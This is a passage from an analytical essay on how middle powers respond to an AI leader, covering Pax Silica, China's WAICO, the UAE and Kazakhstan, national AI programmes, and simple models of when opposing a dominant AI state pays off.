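Several of these governments had also restricted the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek before Pax Silica existed. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot, Australia banned its products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. They cited privacy and security. These restrictions are firmer evidence of wariness towards China than a signature is, although the governments gave up little because American and other chatbots were available.

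Joining could be a much heavier burden for the Philippines. The government has a defence treaty with Washington and a maritime dispute with Beijing, so it has an obvious reason to join. But the plans include a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, and *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it. If public opposition stops the hub, which is still a proposal, the case will resemble Turkey's in 2003, when parliament rejected a bargain the government had negotiated with Washington.

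### The draft letter

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between American-led initiatives and conflicting ones. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the draft says. It describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official said countries that also joined China's organisation could not credibly present themselves as trusted partners.

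The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. No public report has since confirmed that the department sent it. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted, not of American policy.

If Washington adopted the rule, membership would move closer to the exclusive commitments at step five. But the threat Reuters described was exclusion from the coalition, which is a weak penalty because the coalition is non-binding. Most signatories would worry far more about losing access to American chips, a penalty the reported passages do not mention.

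The draft never names China. Brookings notes that "duplicative" could also cover a project by Japan, South Korea and Europe to reduce their dependence on both powers. Helberg's public remarks give this reading some support. XYZ reports that he criticised "digital sovereignty" because it could push countries to invest in inefficient copies of what already exists. But criticising a duplicate investment is much milder than expelling an ally for making one, and Pax Silica's members have kept their national projects.

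### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates has both given up and received more than most signatories. In May 2025 it agreed an AI partnership with Washington that included plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, part of which is Stargate UAE, a project involving OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the Emirates as the main example of a state that aligns from a position of strength. The country had capital, cheap energy and a useful location to offer, and in return got access to advanced models and a place in the American data centre network.

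The Abu Dhabi company G42 made the first concession before the 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, removing Huawei equipment from its systems and selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to the White House, the agreement would have the Emirates fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and bring their security rules closer to American ones. Chip exports to the Emirates still need American licences.

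In June 2026, G42 offered Washington a system that would continuously verify where each advanced American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised, removing the need for periodic audits (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). The system would make it harder to pass chips to China, and would also give the United States a detailed view of what its partner's data centres are doing. This resembles the "panopticon effect" that Farrell and Newman describe in financial networks, although here the weaker side offered the access.

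The United Arab Emirates are the clearest case of bandwagoning for gain among the countries discussed here. They moved towards the leader as AI became more important, paid part of the cost and gave up a rival supplier. But they have not aligned with it fully. They belong to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, and Abu Dhabi develops its own Falcon models. A few years earlier, they had let a purchase of American F-35 fighters stall, partly because they would not remove Huawei from their phone networks.

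The Emirates may have sought protection as well as profit, since they rely on American forces against Iran. Helberg praised their courage during the 2026 Iran war, and Walt might describe the wider relationship as balancing against Iran. But the war came after the AI agreement, whose terms covered chips, investment and security rules, so profit explains the agreement better.

Chatham House warns that alignment is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able to provide access". It advises states that align to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side could suspend them.

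### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The members include Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia, Cameroon and four Central Asian states.

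WAICO's stated purpose is governance, so it does not require members to shut out American suppliers. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape the rules outside the United Nations system, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and says that every nation needs a seat at the table. That seat may be reason enough for a government with no AI industry to join.

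President Xi Jinping also offered 5,000 AI training places over five years. Even if all of them went to the 28 other founders, each country would get an average of about 36 a year. China's freely available open-weight models are probably a bigger attraction, but a country can download those without joining.

Membership is weak evidence of bandwagoning with China, just as signing Pax Silica is weak evidence of bandwagoning with the United States. This is partly because some states in each group were already aligned with its leader. Pakistan already bought about four fifths of its imported weapons from China, and Russia had drawn much closer to Beijing after invading Ukraine in 2022, so neither needed a Chinese success in AI to side with China. Indonesia looks more like a hedger because it joined BRICS in 2025 but holds large annual exercises with American forces.

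### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later his government signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the opening of a conference there, began his speech in Mandarin and proposed Astana as WAICO's regional centre.

Most of Kazakhstan's advanced computing depends on the United States. RUSI reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and that the first started late because it had to wait for an American export licence. The country's two main Kazakh-language models began as versions of Meta's Llama. In June the government signed agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site that Madiyev expects to hold 100,000 chips and cost $10 billion. In exchange, Kazakhstan can offer minerals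 that the United States wants to stop buying from China.

Kazakhstan also works with China on AI. On 18 August, four days after the report about the draft letter, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research. They are working on models for managing water too. Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on their country's membership in both groups, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), but the cooperation with China continued. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both groups in late October.

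Joining both Pax Silica and WAICO is hedging, because it helps keep both suppliers willing to deal, whereas buying chips from one country and research help from another could be ordinary commerce. Kazakhstan borders Russia and China and cannot risk a quarrel with either, and the Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes careful hedging between the major powers as part of its wider foreign policy. But if Washington enforced the draft letter through export licences, Kazakhstan would lose more by leaving Pax Silica than by leaving WAICO, since Huawei could not replace 100,000 Nvidia chips.

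Uzbekistan joined only WAICO but wants American technology too. On 24 August a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said American companies had the most advanced chips and models while China offered much cheaper open ones, and that "we would like to have access to both". Uzbekistan may not be able to count on either country's technology. Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limiting foreign access to some of its leading models.

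### European, Asian and Canadian alternatives

Some American allies are also paying for their own AI capacity. The EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It expects up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU budget, to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

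In August 2025 South Korea committed about 530 billion won to a contest among five consortia to build national models. The rules favour models built from scratch. The internet company Naver dropped out at the first review in January 2026 after using a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Epoch AI's list of notable models now includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. Japan's government said in late 2025 that it planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on domestic AI. The Noetra project is now working in that field.

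Canada has made the most explicit appeal for middle powers to work together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, said they should not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). The next month Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Most of Canada's AI funding still goes to domestic projects, including a C$2 billion programme for computing power that began in 2024.

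Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day. The table shows how long these five companies would take to spend the same amount as each programme.

| Programme | Budget | In US dollars | Equivalent American spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public and private | €30 billion | $35 billion | 18 days |
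| Japan's domestic AI plan, over five years | ¥1 trillion | about $6 billion | 3 days |
| Canada's computing programme | C$2 billion | about $1.4 billion | 18 hours |
| South Korea's model contest | 530 billion won | just under $400 million | 5 hours |

The comparison is rough because not all of the American investment is for AI, and some of the budgets leave out private spending. The American companies also serve customers worldwide, while a national project may only have to meet its government's needs. But better accounting would not close the gap. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI alone would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions.

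These programmes have too little funding to build a rival to the American AI industry, so they are a weak form of balancing. They are more useful as insurance, because a government with a domestic model can keep some services running if an American company withdraws its model, as Anthropic did in June. They don't protect against losing access to American chips, since the Korean and Japanese projects both train on Nvidia's.

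Ordinary industrial policy could produce the same programmes, since governments have long subsidised cars, aircraft and semiconductors without fearing a particular supplier. Rules about control are a better sign of hedging than subsidies. One example is South Korea's preference for models built from scratch. Another is the French government's decision in January 2026 to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams in its departments with a French tool by 2027. That restriction on American suppliers belongs at step two, while France's NATO membership keeps the country at step five in defence.

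Chatham House classes Japan as a hedger because it combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese models. That is accurate for technology, but Japan also has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American bases, and nothing in its AI policy suggests that it might turn to China. Japan is protecting itself against a failure by its ally, which is a much narrower kind of hedging than Kazakhstan's.

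### Fear of the leader, fear of its rival, or gain?

The positions below describe each state's alignment with the United States, because only a few states have had to make a choice about China's AI that required a sacrifice.

| State | Position | What it gave up | Most likely main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea | Step five before AI mattered; hedging in models | Public money for domestic models | Fear of China and North Korea |
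| Philippines | Step five before AI mattered | Possibly land for the hub | Fear of China |
| EU | Step four in AI; most members are at step five in defence | Little so far | Secure supplies and business |
| Emirates | Moved from step three towards step five in AI | Chinese suppliers, capital, privacy of its data centres | Gain |
| Kazakhstan | Step three | Access to minerals | Gain from both sides |
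| Uzbekistan | Step three | Nothing significant yet | Gain from both sides |
| Canada | Step five in defence; hedging in AI | Public money for computing power | Fear of depending on the leader |

Schweller's theory that states bandwagon for gain better explains the choices of states that were not already American allies, though only the United Arab Emirates made a large concession in the hope of gain. Walt's theory, which emphasizes threat, better explains the Asian allies, but their fear of the rival would have kept them close to Washington anyway.

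States that fear the leader have so far hedged rather than opposed it. Canada, where Trump's tariffs and talk of annexation had damaged trust, stayed outside Pax Silica and looked for partners in Europe, but it has not joined WAICO's founders or left its alliances. The Europeans angriest about the June directive also hedged, spending more on their own technology while signing the American declaration through the EU.

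Some governments that seem to join for gain may also be acting out of fear. A government that signs because it worries about losing American chips behaves much like one that signs because it wants more of them. South Korea, for instance, could have either motive or both. Observers could tell the motives apart only if a good alternative supplier appeared, because a government that feared losing American chips would then have less reason to stay.

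## Would dependence on an AI leader prevent a counter-coalition from forming?

No group of states has yet pooled its resources to limit an AI leader's power, and fear of losing access to AI may be one reason. The argument that this fear would keep a counter-coalition from ever forming has four premises:

1. One state pulls far ahead of the others in AI.
2. Most other states rely on its models, chips or cloud services.
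3. A state that opposes the leader loses them, and the loss outweighs what it can expect to gain.
4. The states still willing to oppose the leader are too weak to limit its power.

If all four conditions hold at once, no effective counter-coalition forms. A few states might still sign a treaty against the leader, but they could not hold it back. The argument does not depend on fear of the leader's army, as Walt's theory does, or on hope of a reward, as Schweller's does. A government could dislike the leader, want nothing new from it, and still stay out of a coalition because its banks and hospitals run on the leader's models.

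### Does one state pull far ahead?

A lead of a few months in AI may not give a state much power over others. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. If American firms use AI to find a new material a few months before European firms do, but both then need 24 months to turn it into a product, the lead hardly matters. It matters more as manufacturing speeds up, because the leader can test its product and feed the results back into its AI before its rivals have built theirs. If production took six months, for example, a four-month lead would be two thirds of the production cycle.

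Alex Amadori and co-authors' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until that state can overpower every other. This would not hold if followers could easily copy the leader's advances. Open-weight models have so far stayed about four months behind the best closed ones, which does not look like a runaway lead, but a constant delay can still mean a widening gap in ability if progress accelerates.

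The leader also has to pull away from the other AI power. If China stays close behind the United States, or the reverse, states that want to resist the leader can join its existing rival instead of building one from nothing.

How useful that rival is depends on what it will share. Leicht writes in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that if both powers share their best models only with trusted partners, a middle power has to pick a patron. If both treat AI more like oil, as something to sell, a middle power with enough income can buy from either and balance between them. Leicht thinks the hardest case is one where the United States restricts its models while China, some months behind, spreads its own cheaply. A government would then have to choose between a costly place at the frontier and cheaper alignment with China, and might discover too late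 that it needed the models it had given up. The June 2026 directive and the release of Chinese open-weight models were steps towards that case, although Beijing is reportedly considering limits of its own.

Tom Davidson proposes that middle powers use the rivalry between the United States and China as leverage. He posted the strategy in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, and Forethought later published it as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and thinks the United States might then produce about 99 per cent of the world's output. Because the United States cannot be sure of beating China alone, he advises Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help it and demand access to frontier models and new military technology in return.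 If it refuses, he says they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this threat is far outside what governments now consider.

The threat would also be more believable from some of these states than from others. Taiwan could hardly side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan has island disputes with China. The Netherlands has less to fear from Beijing, but American export rules cover some of ASML's machines. For now, turning to China would protect a state better against losing models than against losing chips. Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank, but Huawei cannot supply chips on anything like Nvidia's scale.

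The argument would be much weaker if China were the leader. The United States already has alliances with most rich democracies, and American firms design the chips those countries use. States that feared a Chinese lead could join an existing coalition, as long as the United States stayed close enough behind China to supply them.

### Does relying on the leader leave a state weak?

A state can depend on foreign AI and still grow richer from it. Davidson suggests that access alone might keep middle powers economically important if two conditions hold. The first is that AI companies capture only a small part of the value their models create, because a model is worth little without factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands. The second is that most of these are outside the United States, as they are today. Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle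 powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

Prices give the first condition some support. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that competition from open-weight models limits what the leading companies can charge, so users keep most of the new value. It compares MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model that costs $1.15 per million output tokens (word fragments), with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. But many customers pay about 22 times as much for the American model, so they must think the cheaper one is not a good substitute for some tasks.

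If the states that adopt AI get most of the gain, a coalition of them would be stronger than the argument assumes, but they would also have more to lose by joining one. Hirschman made the same point about trade, where a break does the most harm to the partner that gains most. Davidson recommends heavy adoption partly because AI companies would then lose more by cutting a country off. But the country would lose more too, and in June 2026 the government, not the company, ordered the cut-off.

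As in Clayton and colleagues' model, a country stands to lose only the difference between the leader's product and the next best. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht expects that difference to be large wherever people compete directly. A defender with weaker AI than its attackers is less safe, and companies with slightly worse systems may lose their customers, much as high-frequency traders lose money by being microseconds slower. He also worries that AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could overwhelm a government with inferior tools. Tests have already found a gap between open and closed models in cyberattacks. His other examples are forecasts and would apply to some industries far more than to others.

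### When is opposing the leader worth it?

A government has to choose a side before it knows whether a coalition will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the leader is worth 4 to a state, belonging to a successful coalition is worth 6, and belonging to a failed one is worth 0. A state that opposes the leader also loses *c*, the cost of losing access to its AI. If the coalition succeeds with probability *p*, opposing is worth 6*p* − *c* on average. The state will oppose only if this is at least 4, which means

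*p* ≥ (4 + *c*)/6

| Loss from a cut-off (*c*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

Once *c* reaches 2, a coalition that might fail is not worth joining, because even success leaves the state with only 4. Above 2, a coalition is not worth joining even if it is certain to succeed.

A state's estimate of *p* depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a coalition of five states succeeds only if all five take part. If each is certain that the other four will join, all five will oppose the leader whenever *c* is below 2. If each expects the others to stay with the leader, none will oppose it, even when *c* is 0. In either case, no state has a reason to change its mind, so expectations alone can decide the result.

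Dependence makes the coalition more vulnerable to doubt about whether its members will join. If each of the other four joins independently with probability *q*, the chance that all of them do is *q*⁴. With no dependence, a state needs *q* to be at least 0.90. When *c* is 1.5, it needs *q* to be at least 0.98, so the risk it can tolerate of any given partner dropping out falls from about one in ten to one in fifty.

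The leader can exploit this by offering separate bargains. If *c* is 0.5, a state needs a 0.75 chance of success to oppose the leader. If the leader raises the value of joining from 4 to 5 for that state alone, the required chance rises to 0.92. When the coalition needs every member, the leader can block it by winning over just one.

These results assume that opponents never regain access. A successful coalition might force the leader to restore it, in which case a state would lose *c* only if the coalition failed. The condition then becomes *p* ≥ (4 + *c*)/(6 + *c*). This threshold is 0.73 when *c* is 1.5 and stays below 1 however large *c* becomes. So dependence rules out a coalition completely only if the damage lasts even when the coalition wins. A short dispute over one model would probably not do that much damage, but several years without new chips could.

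Dependence also deters opposition only if loyal states keep their access, and they may not. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists three reasons for American companies and officials to restrict sales regardless of the customer's politics: rivals may copy models by training on their output, criminals may misuse them, and computing power may run short. In April 2026, Anthropic first released a Mythos model to selected organisations, all of them in the United States. The June directive then shut out allies along with everyone else, which Woodward and Rogoyski take as proof that Washington can withdraw access "without regard to alliances".

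If, in the example, losing access lowers a state's payoff by 1.5 and a loyal state has a 40 per cent chance of losing it anyway, joining is worth 3.4 instead of 4. The chance of success needed to justify opposing the leader then falls from 0.92 to 0.82. If a leader cuts off allies as readily as opponents, it therefore loses much of its leverage over both.

### The vassal's wager

Joining the leader is also risky. Amadori and co-authors call it the "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to pay off, the superpower must win the race, keep control of the systems it builds, and avoid a war with rivals who can see that they are about to lose. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower ignored its sovereignty.

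If each of the first three had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three happening would be only about a third. This is a weaker argument against joining than it may seem, because a war between superpowers or an AI beyond anyone's control would harm the states that stayed out as well as those that joined. These two dangers are a reason to form a coalition only if the coalition would make them less likely, for instance by slowing the race down. A state can, however, avoid the risk of backing the losing superpower by not taking sides.

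Some followers are also more exposed than others. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it has capital and energy that the United States wants. Amadori and co-authors would probably answer that such assets lose their value once the patron has superintelligence. Their conclusion therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. They say the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. In that case, a follower with something to sell would keep some of its bargaining power.

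### Making a cut-off cheaper

States can reduce *c* in advance. Leicht identifies three dangers in buying foreign AI. The supplier may raise prices, ration supply or stop selling altogether. Being able to switch suppliers protects against price rises. Buying from data centres in several countries helps with rationing, but rationing is hard to avoid because nobody can stockpile AI. He thinks no country can fully protect itself against a cutoff either, because running its whole economy on its own models and computing power would bankrupt it in peacetime. He recommends secure national data centres for defence and keeping at least one developer of slightly weaker models among close allies. Mistral could play that role for Europe.

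Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly stockpile advanced chips, support chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Chips can be stored, unlike AI services. In the example, such preparations might work as follows, though the size of each reduction is invented.

| Preparation, added to those above it | *c* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.92 |
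| Open-weight models on the state's own machines | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| A joint stock of chips | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Shared data centres and several suppliers | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The preparations also make each state a more dependable partner, because it has less to lose. With *c* at 0.5, each member of the five-state coalition can tolerate a risk of about 7 per cent that any given partner will drop out, up from 2 per cent. But the leader may see the stockpile growing and act before it is large enough to matter.

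Neither Leicht nor Brookings wants to use these preparations against the United States. Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access", in which a government hosts data centres for American developers under long-term agreements that guarantee access for its public services and companies. He would put little money into national developers, because governments tend to protect them by forcing officials and firms to use worse products, and tend to put off harder decisions while waiting for results.

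Secure imports could make a counter-coalition less likely. They make joining the leader safer but do little to reduce the damage from an open break, because the state's models stay under American control. If a good contract raises the value of joining from 4 to 4.5, a state with a *c* of 1 would need a 0.92 chance of success, up from 0.83, to justify opposing the leader. The added protection is probably worth that to most governments individually, but it may weaken them as a group.

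Brookings proposes more pooling. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", middle powers would share large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets, while each country kept control of its own applications. It advises them to focus on places where it matters who operates the system and under whose law, such as power grids, hospitals and ports, and to make binding promises to one another that their public agencies will buy the results. Binding promises also help reduce doubt about whether partners will stay, since a partner that would lose something by leaving is more likely to remain.

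Brookings expects Washington to object even to this modest plan. The United States could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors, or use its military ties to discourage members. Without any American pressure, one reluctant member government could still delay the project, because changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member's consent.

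### Are the willing too weak?

Some states that might oppose the leader, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, make things its AI programme cannot yet do without, and they could delay the programme by refusing to sell. Amadori and co-authors think they could only delay it, because a superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. Leicht told Reed that the United States has a reason to build one anyway.

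Timing is also a problem for the suppliers, because the leader's installed chips would keep running after deliveries stopped. The coalition would have to bear its own losses for months before the leader felt much effect. Joint stockpiles matter mainly because they would help the coalition last that long.

A coalition could also build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. He suggests Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea as partners. Together they produce about $35 trillion a year, so the project would take less than 0.4 per cent of their income. But no treasury wants to borrow for a model without a clear business plan, and each six-month delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

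The United States could also stop the project at several points. It could refuse to export the chips or deny the engineers the American coding tools that now do much of the work in AI laboratories. It could also retaliate in other areas, such as by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence from Europe. So the coalition would depend on the leader most while it was trying to end its dependence. Leicht still regards such a model as the only complete protection, but expects nobody to build it. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that such a daunting estimate could become a case for doing nothing. The warning is fair, because the cheaper preparations reduce *c* whether or not anyone builds the model.

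Nuclear weapons might make weaker states harder to dominate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring total dominance, including the claim that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Davidson advises nuclear-armed middle powers to make sure they could still retaliate after being attacked, which would give them more leverage even if they never used the weapons.

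But a nuclear arsenal protects a state from invasion, not from losing access to AI. In the example, suppose a failed coalition is worth 2 instead of 0 to a nuclear-armed state, because the leader cannot conquer it afterwards. The chance of success needed is then (2 + *c*)/4. It falls from 0.67 to 0.50 when *c* is 0, but only from 0.92 to 0.88 when *c* is 1.5, and it is still 1 when *c* is 2. Nuclear weapons would therefore help dependent states least.

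Nuclear threats are also badly suited to stopping a gradual technical advance. Amadori and co-authors call the possible red lines "hazy and terminal", because nobody could say exactly which step in AI research had crossed one, and the only response would be catastrophic. Rivals might not even notice the step. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. IAPS, however, thinks that China, at least, would have time to notice a rise lasting months or years. Few middle powers have nuclear weapons in any case, and Britain, which does, relies on the United States to maintain its missiles.

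### Signing before paying

A treaty could let states commit themselves without taking the first losses alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper from Amadori's group, proposes an agreement that would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. They would respond together to dangerous AI research, moving from sanctions to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would target any state racing to superintelligence, including the United States and China.

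The delayed start addresses the problem in the five-state example because a government can show that it is willing without losing *c* before enough others have joined. The population requirement would be harder to meet than the economic one. Leicht's group of rich democracies has about 30 per cent of the world's output but less than 10 per cent of its population. The European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds, but India's interests are very different from Europe's, and it wants American chips. The leader could also punish or reward governments while they were still deciding whether to sign.

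*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes starting with fewer states. Willing states such as France and Britain would begin an open coalition and announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what they would treat as intolerable. A small group can form sooner but has less trade to withhold, so it would have to rely more on the deterrence that Amadori and co-authors consider shaky.

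*The Coalition*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a grave enough threat brings even enemies together, as Hitler brought together the Soviet Union and the Western Allies. But they allied only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A year earlier, after Germany had conquered France, Stalin turned down Britain's appeal to restore the balance of power. If superintelligence would settle the contest, a coalition that waits for proof of the danger could form too late.

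Few governments have treated access to AI as urgent so far. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht cites the Biden administration's January 2025 "diffusion framework," which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on importing American AI chips. The rule split the European Union between tiers and put India in the middle one, yet Leicht found almost no reaction from national leaders. He overstates this slightly, since the European Commission objected publicly. But the affected countries had formed no common front by May, when the Trump administration withdrew the rule. It did so partly to allow a deal with the United Arab Emirates, which had negotiated alone.

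## Can followers rely on the leader to keep its promises?

A state that joins a rising leader often gets its best terms at the start, while the leader still needs partners. Once the leader is strong enough to do without partners, it may withdraw those terms, and no court can force it to honor them. Powell used this commitment problem to explain why opponents sometimes fight a rising power early. It can also deter a state that would like to join.

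A follower's bargaining power shrinks as the gap widens, because it can't get more for its cooperation than that cooperation is worth to the leader. If a country's chip factory saves the leader $10 billion this year, the leader might pay up to $10 billion for its output. Five years later the leader may have built its own factory, so the same output saves it only $1 billion. The most the country can ask for has then dropped by 90%, even if its economy has grown.

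### A two-period example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government plans ten years ahead. If it buys AI from both the leader and a rival, it gets a benefit of 5 a year. If it joins the leader and drops the rival, it gets 8 a year while the leader keeps its terms, but only 1 a year if the leader withdraws them, because the government no longer has another supplier.

The first period lasts *T* years, and the leader keeps its terms throughout because it needs partners. In the second period it keeps them with probability *k*. Joining is then worth 1 + 7*k* a year on average, which is 4 − 7*k* less than buying from both. The government should join if its gain in the first period is at least as large as its expected loss in the second:

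3*T* ≥ (10 − *T*)(4 − 7*k*)

| Length of the first period | Gain in the first period | Loss in the second if the leader withdraws its terms | Chance of a kept promise (*k*) needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 years | 15 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 2 years | 6 | 32 | 0.46 |
| 1 year | 3 | 36 | 0.52 |

If the first period is long, joining is worthwhile even when the leader is certain to break its word, but if it is short, there must be at least about an even chance that the leader will keep it. The leader's speed therefore matters again. In the timetable for Fiammenghi's thresholds, other states had about five years to balance against a leader with a 10 per cent growth advantage, and less than two against one with a 30 per cent advantage. A government that thinks only as far as the next election might join either leader, because most of the losses come later.

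This distrust also hurts the leader. If the first period lasts two years and everyone expects the leader to break its word, it has to offer followers a reward of 16 a year, instead of 3, to make up for their later loss of 32. If it could bind itself to leave followers no worse off than before, a very small reward would be enough.

### Paying potential opponents

Fiammenghi describes three ways for a leader to avoid provoking a coalition after it passes the security threshold. It can hide its ambitions, as Hitler did when he claimed that his aims were limited, though this seldom works for long. It can appeal to shared ideas, as Philip of Macedon did when he presented himself as the continuer of Greek civilisation. Or it can give benefits to the states that might oppose it, as the United States did after the Second World War with its support for Europe's recovery, which included about $13 billion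 under the Marshall Plan. Fiammenghi thinks a more aggressive American policy would probably have provoked European opposition.

The leader has a reason to keep its promises only while the others can still respond. Suppose it gets 3 a year if it keeps them. If it breaks them, it gets 5 in the first year, before the others react, and then 1 a year once they balance against it. Over four years, the leader gets 12 by keeping its promises and 8 by breaking them. But beyond the absolute security threshold the others can no longer balance, so a leader that breaks its promises gets 5 every year, or 20 over four years.

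The states receiving the money can anticipate this. If they turn against the leader in time, the leader loses both the money and the security it bought with it.

The American record only partly fits this. Fiammenghi estimated that the United States had crossed the absolute threshold by 2011, yet it was still paying much of the cost of defending Europe. Either it still gained something from its allies, or it kept its promises for some reason other than need.

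### Institutions and self-restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that institutions can make a leader's promises credible. A state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. It can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to calm their fears of being dominated or abandoned.

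A leader can make its promises credible by joining institutions that "limit the returns to power". Ikenberry compares these institutions to a constitution. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner can't use its victory to take everything permanently. In the same way, weaker states will accept a leader's advantage if rules restrict how the leader can use it. The leader gives up some freedom now, and in return the others commit themselves to an order that suits it.

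The United States committed itself to restraint on an unusual scale between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry thinks democracy made this restraint more believable, because other governments could watch American decisions being argued over in public and had chances to influence them, which he calls "voice opportunities". After the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain was the leading power, a proposed general security guarantee failed because states such as Tsar Alexander's Russia could not make binding commitments. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919, and puts much of the blame for its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness.

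The Americans kept plenty of freedom for themselves, as Ikenberry acknowledges. They have a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the IMF. NATO's treaty requires each member to help an ally under attack, but only with "such action as it deems necessary".

His argument also fits an AI leader less well than a postwar one. A state at the height of its power has a reason to accept rules that may protect it when it declines. A leader that expects AI to keep widening its lead would be giving up more each year for protection it doesn't expect to need.

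### When the leader changes its mind

Institutions can raise the cost of breaking a promise, but a strong leader can still decide to pay that cost. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon ended the American commitment to exchange other governments' dollars for gold, which was central to the postwar monetary system. He did not consult the allies first, and they stayed in the alliance. (This promise failed because the leader had become weaker, since the United States no longer had enough gold.)

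Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, argues that American restraint has since broken down. He distinguishes a benign leader, which burdens its allies only when it must, from a predatory one, which tries to gain more than its partners from every deal. He calls President Trump's second term predatory and says that Trump has reneged even on agreements he negotiated himself. According to Walt, the EU accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025 in the hope of keeping American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised investments in return for lower tariffs. The White House says that its trade deals level the playing field for American farmers and workers. On either view, Japan and South Korea faced new demands despite having been American treaty allies since the 1950s.

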